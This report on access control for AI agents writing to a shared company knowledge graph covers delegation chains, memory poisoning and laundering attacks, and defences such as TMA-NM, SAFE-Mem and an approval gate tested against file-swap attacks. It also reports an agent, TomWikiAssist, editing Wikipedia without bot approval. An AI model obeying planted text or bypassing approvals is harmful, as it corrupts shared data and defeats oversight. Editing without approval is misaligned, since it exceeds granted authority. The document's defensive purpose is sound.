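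Too many agents share a model for the list to name only models, although that would keep it short. All four of SAP's curation agents run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an entry for that model would give them identical rights. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that two deployments of the same model have the same identity at the model level even if they behave differently. The model still matters, because a new version may behave differently under the same instructions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that companies reverify an agent's credentials whenever its model changes.

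Identifying an agent by its running session is much more specific. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes SPIFFE, a standard under which a running program proves its identity and receives a credential that lasts for minutes. The company could then cut off one misbehaving session without affecting the others. But the credential shows only which program is making the request, not whose task the program is doing. As Otsuka and colleagues note, it also can't show what the program will do next.

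Many companies instead identify the software that runs the agent. According to Otsuka and colleagues, 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys, and only 21.9% give agents their own identities. If a trainee and a security engineer use the same agent software with the same key, the database can't distinguish between them. Having the software report its user doesn't help much, since compromised software could report anyone. *aiAuthZ* (2026) therefore requires each person's messages to carry a code computed with that person's secret key. The agent software must refer to the latest verified message in every tool call.

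If an agent uses a person's own login, the database can identify whose task it is, but the agent gets too many rights. A security engineer who asked an agent to tidy up billing-api's code would also give it the right to run record-approval. If the agent then approved quickpay, the log would show the engineer's name. Agents can also keep running after the person has left, so the *Singapore Consensus* recommends that companies decide in advance whether the agents' credentials will expire, transfer to someone else or need fresh authorisation.

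The best choice is probably a combination. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that each agent have its own short-lived identity and a token that names the person, the task, the permitted tools and an expiry time. The user in the company's access relation would then be something like "a coding-agent session, working for Dana on billing-api until 6 p.m.", where Dana is a developer on the Payments team. The expiry time means that the clock must be protected too. Clark and Wilson gave the example of a procedure valid only at certain hours, which requires a trustworthy clock and someone to certify that the procedure reads it properly.

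Rule E3 has to cover the token as well as the session, because a token that works for anyone who holds it is no better than a shared password. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) built a system that ties each token to one session's identity. It accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. A stolen token did work if the attacker could also present the victim's session identity, so the check depends on how reliably the system identifies sessions. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind.

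### Access relations for three writers

Suppose three programs write to the company graph. The extractor is an ordinary program, with no language model, that reads build files after every merge. A coding agent works on billing-api for Dana. A curation agent reads the notes that other agents leave and groups the duplicates. The company could give them these access relations:

```
(extractor, record-dependency,
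   (dependsOn and runsIn triples of all services, approvedFor triples))
(extractor, remove-dependency,
   (dependsOn triples of all services))

(coding agent for Dana, record-dependency,
   (dependsOn and runsIn triples of billing-api, approvedFor triples))
(coding agent for Dana, add-note,
   (note records of billing-api))

(curation agent, merge-notes,
   (note records of all services))
```

The entries for record-dependency include runsIn triples because the procedure checks whether a service is in production. A note record holds the note's author, date and origin, but not its content, which stays unconstrained.

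None of the three can run record-approval or change who owns a service. The extractor can update every service's dependencies because it treats every build file the same way, and no text in a file can make it do anything else. The coding agent can update records only for the service it is working on. A cautious company could remove its right to run record-dependency, since the extractor will find the new library after the merge.

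The curation agent needs the most care because it reads notes about every service, so a single hostile note could influence what it does across the whole graph. Its only procedure therefore links duplicate notes without changing their text, author or origin. If the agent could rewrite notes, an attacker who planted one note about an obscure service might get the agent to change the retry note on billing-api.

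Sessions start and stop too often for anyone to list them individually. Clark and Wilson expected lists to use wild cards for classes of procedures and data, and the company would also need wild cards for users, such as "any coding-agent session working for a member of the Payments team". Under rule C3, someone would have to check which sessions each pattern matches. If the company looked up the right team in the graph's ownedBy triples, anyone who could change a service's owner could also change who may write about it. Backstage warns against using ownedBy to grant permissions.

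### Delegation along a chain

Agents often pass parts of a task to other agents. Each handoff in effect creates a new access relation while the system is running, but rule E4 allows only people who can certify the procedures to change the list. The company can reconcile handoffs with E4 by requiring that each one only narrow what an agent may do. No agent then gains a right that a certifier hasn't already granted to everyone above it in the chain.

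Brown's Quipu follows this rule. If A₁, A₂, ..., Aₙ are the sets of named graphs to which each party in a chain may write, the last agent may write only to graphs that are in all of them:

A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ ... ∩ Aₙ

Suppose Dana asks a planning agent to switch billing-api to another library. The planning agent gives the work to a coding agent, which asks a release agent to write up the change. The release agent also works for the security team, so it has permission to write approvals.

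| Party | May write to | What the chain may write to so far |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | Dependencies, notes, ownership | Dependencies, notes, ownership |
| Planning agent | Everything (a wild card) | Dependencies, notes, ownership |
| Coding agent | Dependencies, notes | Dependencies, notes |
| Release agent | Notes, approvals | Notes |

The release agent can write notes for Dana but not approvals, even though it can write approvals for the security team. This prevents the confused deputy problem, in which someone who lacks a right uses a program that has it to act for them. If the release agent could write only approvals, the intersection would be empty, and Quipu would refuse the write and report what the chain holds. It never falls back on the last agent's own rights.

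The wild card leaves the set unchanged, so it is safe only if another party in the chain has limits. If every party had a wild card, the agent could write anywhere. Quipu also requires separate authority to change a graph's trust label, because otherwise an agent allowed to write notes could mark its own notes as trusted.

Quipu grants rights over named graphs, while access relations pair procedures with data. To extend the rule, the company would have to intersect whole pairs. Suppose Dana may run record-dependency on billing-api and add-note on refunds-api, and her agent may run record-dependency on refunds-api. If the system intersected procedures and services separately, it would let the agent run record-dependency on refunds-api, which Dana can't do. Dana and her agent have no pair in common, so the system should refuse the agent's request.

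Recording a delegation chain does not by itself reduce the permissions passed along it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) notes that token exchange, a common web standard, can list who is acting for whom but doesn't calculate smaller permissions at each step. The record can also get lost. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes chains in which one agent summarises the task for the next, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the person.

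Dantuluri and Sundi examined four widely used ways of building agents. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen did not restrict an agent that had received work from another, and the Model Context Protocol offered only partial protection. They then simulated 2,000 handoffs in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. An attacker who took over the last agent could perform all 8,100 if each agent passed on its full credential, but only 1.5 on average if permissions were narrowed at each step. The permission check took about 2.6 microseconds.

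Permissions can also change while a chain is active. In *AgentCap* (2026), each agent signs what it passes on. Each time the last agent acts, the system checks every signature and every possible revocation again, without reusing earlier results. A shared agent, such as the company's curator, may have several chains leading to it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a system that lets such an agent keep its access while at least one independent chain is still valid. The curator could therefore keep working after Dana left the company if another team had also authorised it.

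### What the writer has read

An attacker who takes over an agent can still use the few rights its task requires. Suppose Dana's coding agent searches the web for advice on payment failures and finds a page where an attacker has written that the bank now accepts ten calls and that AI agents should remember this. The agent runs add-note. The session is genuine, Dana authorised it, and the access relation covers both the procedure and billing-api, so the system accepts the note.

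The access relation does not include what the writer has read. A clerk in 1987 might also have believed a forged letter, but an agent can mistake text it reads for an instruction. Biba's levels would account for what the agent reads, but much of its ordinary work would then need a special exception.

The company could label each note with its origin, but the label may be wrong by the time another agent reads the note. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, by Yedidel Louck, uses the word laundering for changes that hide an untrusted origin without any trusted party vouching for the content. It identifies three ways this can happen:

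- An agent summarises a web page in its own words. The store labels the summary as the agent's own note and loses the link to the page.
- A trusted tool repeats untrusted text. If an attacker writes a support ticket and the company's search tool returns it, the store may label the result as coming from the tool.
- An attacker plants the same claim in several places. A store that counts agreement as evidence then treats the copies as confirmation.

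Laundering can happen without an attacker. Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *SAFE-Mem* that the same loss of origin can turn a statement about one person into a supposed fact about another. They also tested a consensus-based defence against repetition. When an attacker planted five paraphrased copies of a false memory, 68.1% of attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded with the defence, compared with 76.5% without it.

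### TMA-NM: fixing authority when the memory is written

Louck's system, TMA-NM, decides what a memory may be used for based on its origin. When a memory enters the store, a trusted program outside the model labels its origin according to the channel it arrived through, so nothing in the text can change the label.

| Origin | What the memory may do |
|---|---|
| The user, or a trusted tool | Justify an action |
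| The agent's own note | Inform answers |
| A web page or other untrusted source | Justify no action |

A memory that draws on several sources takes the label of the least trusted one, so an agent's summary of an untrusted web page stays untrusted however harmless it sounds. A tool's output takes the lowest label among the inputs to that call. Even when all the inputs are trusted, the output is trusted only if the tool is on an approved list. The rule is strict because the system can't inspect how a tool produced its output.

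Before a consequential action such as a payment or a change of settings, TMA-NM looks at the value that matters, such as the account to pay, and goes through these steps:

1. If no untrusted memory suggested the value, it allows the action.
2. If at least two independent trusted parties support the value, it allows the action.
3. If the user has just authorised this action, it allows the action and uses up the authorisation.
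4. Otherwise, it refuses.

Two parties count as independent only if they have separate identities, different administrators and no common source of data. A company's supplier register and a bank's confirmation service would qualify, but two services from one vendor would not. It is harder to say whether two AI agents could qualify. The user's authorisation covers one tool, one value and one amount, so an attacker can't switch the recipient after the user has agreed.

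Louck used a program to check the rule in a small formal model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two supporters. None of the 3,270 states the model could reach allowed an untrusted memory to cause a consequential action without the required support. The program found a violation without origin labels, and also for defences that rely on a memory's content or on derivation links that paraphrasing can break. The attacker needed only to get text into the store, have the agent paraphrase it and wait for the agent to act.

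A second computer-checked result shows that each step preserves the safety property. Louck argues by hand that this holds for any number of memories and sessions.

The experiments used eight language models from six companies. This table shows how often attacks succeeded against each type of defence, with the three kinds of laundering averaged together:

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
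|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% |
| Judge the content | 0% | 68% |
| Follow derivation links | 0% | 47% |
| Track untrusted data within one session | 84% | 68% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% |

Two of the other defences did no better against laundering than no defence at all. TMA-NM allowed every legitimate action that had enough support, and asked the user to confirm legitimate actions that rested only on an untrusted source. Louck wrote the rule representing each rival defence, so the figures compare types of defence rather than particular products. TMA-NM's zero attack success rates follow largely from its design, since its rule forbids what the attacks attempt. Stronger evidence comes from four attacks published by other researchers, which succeeded in 38.2% of attempts against undefended agents and in none of 1,152 attempts against TMA-NM.

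The results depend on correct labels. If an attacker controls a trusted tool, its output carries a trusted label. In one test, attackers who controlled two independent trusted parties succeeded 67% of the time, and requiring three supporters stopped them. TMA-NM may also fail to track a value that the agent assembles from fragments in its own reasoning.

The larger limitation for the company is TMA-NM's scope. The system governs actions based on memories, but it lets untrusted memories influence answers and doesn't cover memory that agents share. The company could treat each write to the graph as a consequential action, but the labels would also have to stay attached to the triples, and every agent that read the triples would have to run software that enforced the labels. Louck suggests extending the system across agents as future work.

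### Three other designs

*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar system modelled on how operating systems protect computer memory. Each piece of an agent's memory has a label listing its owner, the tasks that may use it, its sources and its level of authority. The system checks the label when content enters the model's context, when the agent stores or retrieves it, and when it supplies a value to a tool.

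ClawMMU is stricter than TMA-NM about the agent's own notes. It treats the model as an untrusted input, because text the model has read can steer what it writes. Anything the model writes therefore gets the lowest level, called Evidence, until its owner raises it. To handle sources that turn out to be bad, ClawMMU gives every source a counter, and each derived memory stores the counters of all its sources. If Dana revoked the web page, its counter would go up, and every note based on the page would fail the next check, even one restored from a backup.

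ClawMMU guarantees that untrusted content can't gain the owner's authority or supply a protected value in an external action. The guarantee depends on a reviewed list of which values to check for each tool, and a mistake in that list is the main remaining risk. Hu and colleagues have not yet implemented the design.

Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, trust only what the user types or confirms. All tool output starts out untrusted, and the main agent doesn't see it. It sees a placeholder, while a second model with no tools reads the stored content and finds the relevant part. When the agent wants to use that content, the user or another model sees the exact value and accepts or rejects it. Jiang and colleagues proved two properties for agents with a single user and checked the proofs in the proof-checking language Lean:

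- Every value that reaches a sensitive tool is one that the user typed or accepted for that tool.
- If two runs have the same user input and random choices, and the user sees the same displays and makes the same decisions, the agent behaves in the same way, whatever the hidden content was.

The proofs cover runs of any length. They assume that labels are correct, stored content never changes and the display shows the real value. The first proof also assumes that every acceptance of a value is intentional. A confirmation covers a value and a tool but not the purpose. If Dana accepted quickpay as an input to record-dependency for an internal test service, the agent could later use quickpay with record-dependency for billing-api without asking her again.

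PerMIT also has a version for shared memory, in which an entry becomes available without further checks once enough different users have confirmed it. At the reviewer accuracy Jiang and colleagues assumed, a poisoned entry has at most a 0.896% chance of getting through on each attempt. The risk rises if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. In live tests with up to 90 agents, none of 12 planted entries got through.

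SAFE-Mem differs from the others in deciding which uses a memory can serve. It ranks claims in five kinds: description, attribute, preference, rule and permission. Each claim also has an authority, which is the strongest kind its source can establish. The system uses the lower of the two:

effective level = min(kind, authority)

A web page can establish only descriptions. If a page claims that the security team has approved quickpay, the claim is worded as a permission but has only the authority of a description. An agent could use it to answer "What does that page say about quickpay?", but the system would withhold it if someone asked "May we use quickpay in production?"

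Li, Kang and colleagues proved that external text can't count as more than a description unless a user endorses it, however many copies an attacker plants. The proof assumes the system correctly records each sentence's source. In practice, results also depend on a language model working out what kind of claim each question needs. In tests on four models, 1.5% to 6.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 10.9% to 49.8% without a defence.

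They also tested a shared store of medical queries, where one user planted misleading examples to make another user's agent look up the wrong patient. The agent wrote code for the wrong patient in 72.4% of cases, but SAFE-Mem blocked all of that code because the patient number came only from another user's entries. When the researchers removed the check on whose authority an entry carried, 44.4% of the attacks ran. Of these tests, this one is closest to the company's situation. But SAFE-Mem's limits apply to people, and the company would need limits for services, since Dana may speak for billing-api but not for refunds-api.

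| System | What it guarantees | What it assumes | Memory shared between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMA-NM | Untrusted memories can't cause consequential actions without two independent supporters or the user's authorisation | Correct origin labels and supporters that really are independent | Excluded |
| ClawMMU | Untrusted content can't gain authority or supply protected values to tools | Software the model can't bypass and a correct list of protected values | Separated by owner and task, in a design nobody has built |
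| PerMIT | Sensitive tools receive only values the user typed or accepted | Correct labels, accurate displays and deliberate decisions | A limit on the probability of harm |
| SAFE-Mem | External text serves only as a description unless a user endorses it | Correct records of where each sentence came from | One user's authority doesn't extend to another |

None of the four systems guarantees that a memory is true. If Dana herself typed that the bank accepts ten calls, all four would treat the claim as trusted.

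### The cost of strict inheritance

A coding agent often reads untrusted text, such as library documentation, bug reports and search results. If everything it writes inherits the lowest integrity label among its sources, most of its output may be unusable.

Li, Kang and colleagues measured this by applying TMA-NM's labels to answers as well as actions and withholding every memory that derived from external content. An undefended agent could recall between 71.5% and 79.5% of the things users had explicitly asked it to remember, depending on the model. With the strict labels, it could recall only between 2.0% and 9.6%, because most of the requests had arrived alongside external content and the memories inherited its label. In the medical test, the same rule removed 70.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, while SAFE-Mem removed 2.0%.

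This is consistent with Louck's finding that TMA-NM blocked no legitimate actions that had enough support, because Louck let untrusted memories inform answers. But when Li, Kang and colleagues tried a looser version that restricted only security-relevant values, 39.4% of attacks still affected the agent's answers in one test. SAFE-Mem avoids much of the loss by labelling each sentence separately. If Dana writes "Remember that we only use approved libraries" and pastes in a web page, her sentence keeps her authority and the page gets its own label.

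Certified procedures can also reduce the number of valid writes that strict inheritance blocks. If the agent learned about quickpay from an untrusted page, strict inheritance would stop it from recording the dependency without further support, even if the build file lists quickpay. But record-dependency checks the build file and the approval itself, so it doesn't matter where the suggestion came from.

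The company could therefore add a fourth item to each access relation, stating which origins the procedure accepts:

| Procedure | Origins it accepts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| record-dependency | Any | The procedure checks the build file and the approval |
| add-note | Any, but the note keeps the lowest label among its sources | The procedure can't check the content |
| merge-notes | Any, but the group takes the lowest label among its notes | Agreement between notes may come from a single source |
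| record-approval | Only the security engineer's own input | The triple records that person's decision |

Under these rules, if both agents had been reading the web, the true note that retries stop at three would have the same low label as the false one about ten calls. Dana could raise the true note's label by confirming it, but she would have to know which note was right. Nobody has good figures for how often people would be asked to confirm notes. Louck didn't measure how often two independent sources are available in ordinary work, and Hu and colleagues say they still plan to measure the number of confirmations.

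## Who must certify procedures and approve writes

An access relation protects the graph only if the procedure it names is sound and the full list of relations makes sense. People have to judge both, and two Clark-Wilson rules apply separation of duty to those judgements. Under rule E4, anyone who can certify a procedure may not run it. Rule C3 requires someone to confirm that the list splits each sensitive task between several parties.

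### Certifying a procedure without running it

In the 1987 paper that NIST reprinted, Clark and Wilson called the ban in E4 perhaps the most basic rule of separation of duty. Their informal version is broader than E4 because it covers anyone who may create or certify a procedure. It applies "at least against production data", so a developer could still test her own procedure on a practice copy.

The word "create" matters because a coding agent's job is to change programs. The record-dependency procedure is a program too, stored in a repository that an agent may be able to edit. Suppose Dana's agent removes the approval check from record-dependency while fixing a bug, then runs the procedure to add an unapproved library to billing-api. The access relation allows the run, and the graph becomes invalid.

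To prevent this, the company could stop any agent that runs a procedure from merging changes to that procedure's code. It would also have to treat each merge as a new version, which the database must not run until somebody certifies it. The certifier could be an engineer who has no right to record dependencies. This works for procedures that change occasionally, but not for agents that write a new procedure for every task.

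Separating a program's authors from its users may not be enough when programs make the decisions. Sandhu (1990), in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, discusses a payment that one person prepares, another approves and a third issues. If software made these decisions, he wanted three separate programs, with no programmer able to modify all three. Some had argued that a single program could do all three jobs, provided its programmer didn't use it in production. In the company graph, Sandhu's rule would mean that no developer or coding agent could edit all three of security scan, record-approval and record-dependency.

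### Wikidata's bots

Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, has certified automated writers since 2012. *Approving Automation* (Farda-Sarbas, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) studies the requests people must file before running a bot, a program that edits automatically. The outcome, which Wikidata calls approval, is closer to certification because the community judges a task once and then lets the edits run.

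To request approval for a bot on Wikidata, its operator describes the task, names the data sources and links to the code. Operators often must also make 50 to 250 test edits. Other editors discuss whether Wikidata needs the task and whether the bot does it properly. If they agree, a user with special rights marks the account as a bot. The operator must file a new request if the task changes substantially.

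Farda-Sarbas and colleagues examined 681 requests that the community had decided by July 2018, 600 of which it accepted. An average of five people took part in each request, including whoever announced the decision. Some requests failed because the operator hadn't specified the task well enough, and others because editors couldn't agree on how a bot should do the task.

The process satisfies part of E4, since operators can't certify their own bots. But it lets the person who wrote a bot run it, which Clark and Wilson's broader version of the rule would forbid. Enforcement is also weaker than certification. Farda-Sarbas and colleagues cite an earlier study that found 2 to 3% of the edits attributed to humans, more than a million, came from unidentified bots. Rule E1 would have required Wikidata to refuse those edits, whether or not they were correct.

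### TomWikiAssist

Wikipedia, which Wikidata supports, had a similar problem with an AI agent called TomWikiAssist. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, had told it to add missing material. It chose the articles itself and edited them without anyone's approval. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026), editors identified the account as an AI agent in early March 2026 and blocked it indefinitely for running unapproved bot scripts.

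A 12 March post on the agent's own blog accepted that the block followed Wikipedia's policies, because nobody had applied for approval, but complained that the edits had been accurate and properly cited. Rule E1 makes no exception for accurate edits, and an uncertified writer's good record doesn't show what it will write next.

Editors blocked the agent under the existing bot policy. A stricter guideline on AI-generated text followed on 20 March. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that it bars such text from new and existing articles, although editors may still use language models to suggest refinements to their own writing. The bot policy concerns whether the community has examined an automated task, whereas the new guideline prohibits a kind of content even if a person submits it.

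The block also came late, after the agent had, by its own account, been editing for weeks. Wikipedia accepts edits first and looks for unapproved bots afterwards, so readers could see the agent's text in the meantime. A company whose other agents act on new facts within minutes would have more reason to make its database reject writes from uncertified agents.

### Splitting a task between several parties

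Rule C3 is harder to apply than E4 because someone has to examine the access list as a whole. Clark and Wilson warned that the decisions for different procedures interact, so the security officer can easily make mistakes. An entry that looks harmless on its own may give an agent the last permission it needs to complete a task.

Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, turned the requirement into a precise test. Suppose a task needs the permissions p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ, and the company wants at least k users to take part, where k is at least 2 and at most n. If P(u) is the set of permissions that user u holds, the list passes when, for every choice of k − 1 users:

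P(u₁) ∪ P(u₂) ∪ ... ∪ P(uₖ₋₁) does not contain all of p₁, p₂, ..., pₙ

With k = 2, no single user may hold every permission, and with k = 3, no two users may hold them all between them. In one of the paper's examples, buying goods takes four permissions and the policy requires three people. Neither Alice nor Bob holds all four permissions, but together they do, so the list fails the policy.

The test treats permissions as unrelated. In the company graph, each permission should therefore name a procedure and the data that procedure may change. The company must also look for permissions that indirectly grant others. For example, an agent that isn't listed as a user of record-approval could still make it approve anything if the agent can change the procedure's code.

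When a task requires at least two people (k = 2), a program only has to check each user's permissions in turn. For arbitrary k, the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. But the time grows steeply only with k, so a company that wants two or three people per task can run the test whenever its access list changes.

Many companies instead give permissions to roles and forbid anyone from holding certain roles together. A system can check such rules quickly, but Li and colleagues proved that determining whether a set of them guarantees the intended separation is also coNP-complete, even when the policy requires only two people. Banning combinations of roles can't enforce separation if one role already contains every permission for a task.

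### A list that passes and still fails

Suppose approving a library takes two steps. The record-scan procedure adds a triple stating that the library has passed a security scan. The record-approval procedure adds the approvedFor triple if it finds a scan triple. The company wants two people to take part, and its security engineers, Ana and Ben, swap jobs every day.

| Day | Ana may run | Ben may run | Does any user hold both permissions? |
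|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | record-scan | record-approval | No |
| Tuesday | record-approval | record-scan | No |

On Monday, Ana records that quickpay has passed a scan she never ran. On Tuesday, she approves it. The access list passes the test on both days, even though Ana has completed the whole task alone. Li and colleagues describe the same problem with a buyer who places an order, loses permission to place orders, and then gains permission to authorise payments. They suggest either cancelling any unfinished tasks before the system removes a permission or keeping a history of who has done what.

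Some systems only stop a user from activating two conflicting roles in the same session. As Li and colleagues point out, the user can finish one session, start another with the second role and complete the task. Agents make this easier to exploit because their sessions are short, and a coding agent might do it within minutes.

One person may also appear under several names. In a position paper that NIST published with the 1987 workshop's findings, William Murray described software that barred people from holding certain permissions together. Managers gave two user identities to anyone whose job required both. They meant no harm, but Murray thought the controls were then "hopelessly confused if not compromised". With agents, Dana could do the same without a manager's help by starting one session that requests a change and another that approves it. The company should therefore count both sessions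 as Dana when it tests the list.

### Keeping a history of each task

The test by Li and colleagues is an example of static separation, which limits the permissions people hold. Dynamic separation limits what they do within a task. A person may have permission to do every step, but may do only one of them in the same task.

Sandhu (1988), in *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, proposed a notation for this and refined it in his 1990 paper. Each item of work carries a list of its steps and the role that may perform each one. For the approval of quickpay, the list might be:

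```
record-scan      • engineer;
record-approval  • engineer;
```

When someone completes a step, the system replaces the role with that person's name. After Monday, the list would read:

```
record-scan      • Ana;
record-approval  • engineer;
```

The system requires a different person for each step, so it would block Ana from approving quickpay on Tuesday. Ana and Ben could both hold both permissions all the time, with no need for the daily swap. The method also lets a supervisor stand in for an absent clerk, as long as the supervisor doesn't approve the same piece of work.

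This wouldn't be practical for everything in a graph, because thousands of writes may mention billing-api over the years and the company doesn't have a different person for each one. Sandhu solved the equivalent problem for bank accounts by separating short-lived items, such as a payment voucher, from long-lived ones, such as an account. The voucher carries its full history, which rarely exceeds a dozen steps. The account changes only as a side effect of completing a voucher.

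The company could treat a request to approve a library as its voucher. The request would name everyone who had worked on it, and no procedure would add an approvedFor triple to the graph without a request whose last step was complete.

Clark and Wilson thought dynamic separation was so difficult that it should be optional in any formal standard, but Sandhu argued that systems could provide it fairly easily. Two people may still conspire, so Clark and Wilson suggested choosing people for a step at random so that conspirators could not count on getting the same task.

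### Ways to approve a single write

The company can approve individual writes in several ways, which suit different facts.

| Who approves the write | Where it could work in the company graph | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, if it passes the write gate | A dependency that the extractor reads from a build file | The gate enforces only the rules it has |
| A fixed checker, which applies a written policy to each request | An agent's request to remove a dependency | Attackers can look for actions that the policy doesn't cover |
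| The owner of that part of the graph | A note about how billing-api handles retries | Some facts concern several owners |
| A person, for listed kinds of write | A library's approval or a change of owner | A busy person may approve without looking closely |
| Another agent | Links between notes that seem to be duplicates | It may make the same mistakes as the writer |

These options can work together. An owner may be a person or an agent, and a fixed checker can decide which requests need a person.

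### Review by domain experts

Bykampadi, Mokaria and colleagues (2026), in *From Extraction to Governed Memory*, combine ownership with review by agents. Their system, MAGG, builds knowledge graphs from documents and divides each graph into domains. Every domain has an "expert" that controls what enters it. The experts are language models, not people. A write goes through three stages:

1. **Propose.** Extraction agents submit a triple with the passage that supports it.
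2. **Decide.** The expert compares the triple with the passage and with related facts in its domain. It then approves, rejects, revises or escalates the triple.
3. **Commit.** The system records the decision and the reason, and adds the triple if the expert approved or revised it. An escalated triple stays out until it gets a later approval.

A thing can belong to more than one domain. In the company graph, (billing-api, dependsOn, fastpay) might concern both the payments expert and the security expert.

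The researchers compared four ways of admitting triples from 100 scientific texts. They scored the results against a benchmark, allowing for small differences in names:

| Method | Triples admitted | Share that matched the benchmark | Share of the benchmark found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 2,881 | 11.9% | 49.0% |
| Check for supporting text | 2,912 | 12.3% | 51.0% |
| One reviewer for the whole graph | 1,599 | 19.4% | 44.4% |
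| Domain experts | 1,077 | 24.0% | 36.9% |

The figures in the third column are low partly because the benchmark doesn't list every true fact in the texts. Two people therefore judged a sample of triples without knowing which method had admitted them, and a third settled disagreements. The text at least partly supported 34 of the 40 triples that only the domain experts had admitted, compared with 25 of the 40 that only the unreviewed method had admitted. It also supported all 20 triples that experts had revised.

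Review made the graph cleaner but kept out true facts that the unreviewed graph contained. It also used more tokens. Building the graph took about 80,000 tokens per document with domain experts and 29,000 without review. In a separate run of the review stage alone, the domain experts used 1,309 tokens per proposed triple and the single reviewer used 123.

Despite the good results, revision conflicts with separation of duty, because an expert that changes a triple and then admits it both writes and approves the new version. For constrained facts, the company could send revised triples back to the writer or on to a second reviewer. Every agent in the experiment used GPT-5, so it is also unclear how much independence the experts provided.

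### Approval tied to evidence

Quipu, the graph database with a write gate, reserves some decisions for people. Suppose a policy requires approval for any change to a service's owner, and an agent tries to move billing-api from the Payments team to another team. As Brown describes it, the process works like this:

1. Quipu refuses the write and creates a decision request. The request names the policy and the item, and includes an expiry time and a hash of the evidence.
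2. A person approves or rejects the request. The decision carries the same hash.
3. The agent tries again, and Quipu accepts the write if it finds a matching approval.

The database doesn't hold a transaction open while the person decides. Quipu refuses the write if the request expires or has both an approval and a rejection.

If the agent changed the evidence after the person reviewed it, the hash would change and the approval would no longer apply. SAP's system lacks this protection, because its developers approve notes that an agent then rewrites. In Brown's Census test, a script standing in for the person approved one request and rejected another, so the test shows that Quipu follows the decisions it receives but doesn't measure how well people make them.

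### Separation of duties for privileged agents

Stronger evidence that an approval needs such a tie comes from Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*. Jing studied agents that run commands and change files on a Windows computer, which can do more immediate damage than a false triple. The design has four roles:

- A planner drafts an action.
- A policy gate allows it, denies it or asks a person. If nobody answers in time, the gate treats the silence as a rejection.
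- An executor checks the gate's decision again and carries out the action.
- An auditor reviews the log on a schedule.

The agent can send the gate an ordinary command or a typed request with an operation, a file path and other fixed inputs. Typed requests resemble the company's typed operations, and the gate can process them without interpreting command syntax. The gate follows 17 written rules and uses no language model. The rules and the log are outside the area the agent can change.

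An early version tied each approval to the description of an action but not to the file that would run. An attacker could get a harmless file approved, then swap it for another before it ran. In two of seven such attacks, the system deleted a decoy file. Jing then tied the approval to a hash of the file's exact contents, and all seven attacks failed. Across a wider set of 31 attacks on approvals, checking the file again just before running it raised the share blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%. Another early version accepted an approval more than once, so Jing made each approval valid for a single use.

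The main experiment used 117 commands designed to get dangerous actions past the rules, and 54 harmless tasks:

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the text of a command | 43.6% | 0% |
| Full design without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Full design with a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

A sandbox is an operating-system barrier that limits which files a program can change. It provided a large part of the protection. It also caused all of the refusals of harmless tasks, because it blocked changes in some folders where the gate allowed them.

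These results don't depend on a careful human reviewer, because Jing assumed that the agent would approve its own request whenever the gate asked for a person's approval. An attentive person might have stopped more attacks. The sandbox figures came from a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 relevant attacks on the real one, five (7.6%) had an effect, but they weren't the five that the model had predicted. One deleted a file on a different disk volume, which the sandbox should have prevented.

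Telling a language model to seek approval worked much worse than the fixed gate. Jing gave three models that instruction and asked them to judge commands themselves. They allowed 78.1% of openly dangerous actions and 94.7% of disguised ones. They cost an average of $0.22 per decision, while the fixed gate used no tokens.

The gate had other drawbacks. When eight programs wrote to the log at once, it lost 31.3% of their records. A file lock stopped the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long. With 50,000 lines in the log, looking up a recent approval took 164 milliseconds. Jing cut this to 0.83 milliseconds by starting the search from the newest entry. Jing tested the gate on one computer and didn't study agents that conspire with one another.

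### When agents write faster than people read

People often object to human approval because reviewers can't keep up. Brown raises this objection about graph databases. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed Wikipedia's new guideline, likewise told Adair that an agent can work day and night and cause disruption on a larger scale than a human editor could.

A rough calculation supports the objection. Suppose 50 agents each propose 20 facts a day, and a person needs two minutes to check one. Checking all 1,000 would take more than 33 hours, so it would require more than four people working eight-hour days. A single reviewer could check 240 a day, and the backlog would grow by 760. The reviewer could go faster by reading less carefully, but approval would then be weak evidence that a fact is correct.

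This is a good argument against sending every write to a person, but a much weaker one against certification, because the work of certifying a procedure doesn't grow with the number of times agents run it. On Wikidata, discussing and deciding the 681 requests took roughly 7,000 edits over nearly six years. One study that Farda-Sarbas and colleagues cite found that bots made 88% of all Wikidata edits.

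If the company asked people to review only library approvals and changes of owner, and these made up 10 of the 1,000 proposals, the reviews would take one person 20 minutes a day. Requiring human approval for more kinds of writes isn't always safer. Murray warned that finer controls add administrative work, which can leave rules inaccurate or out of date, and complexity, which can hide mistakes and malice.

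Requests can still pile up if an agent malfunctions or an attacker floods the queue. In both Quipu and Jing's design, an unanswered request expires and the action stays blocked. This protects the data but delays legitimate work, and reviewers under pressure may start approving requests without checking them. Limiting each agent's open requests would at least stop one agent from taking up all of a reviewer's time.

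Procedures can't verify retry notes, and the Payments team may have too many notes to read. The company could ask the team to confirm only the notes that agents would rely on for a risky change.

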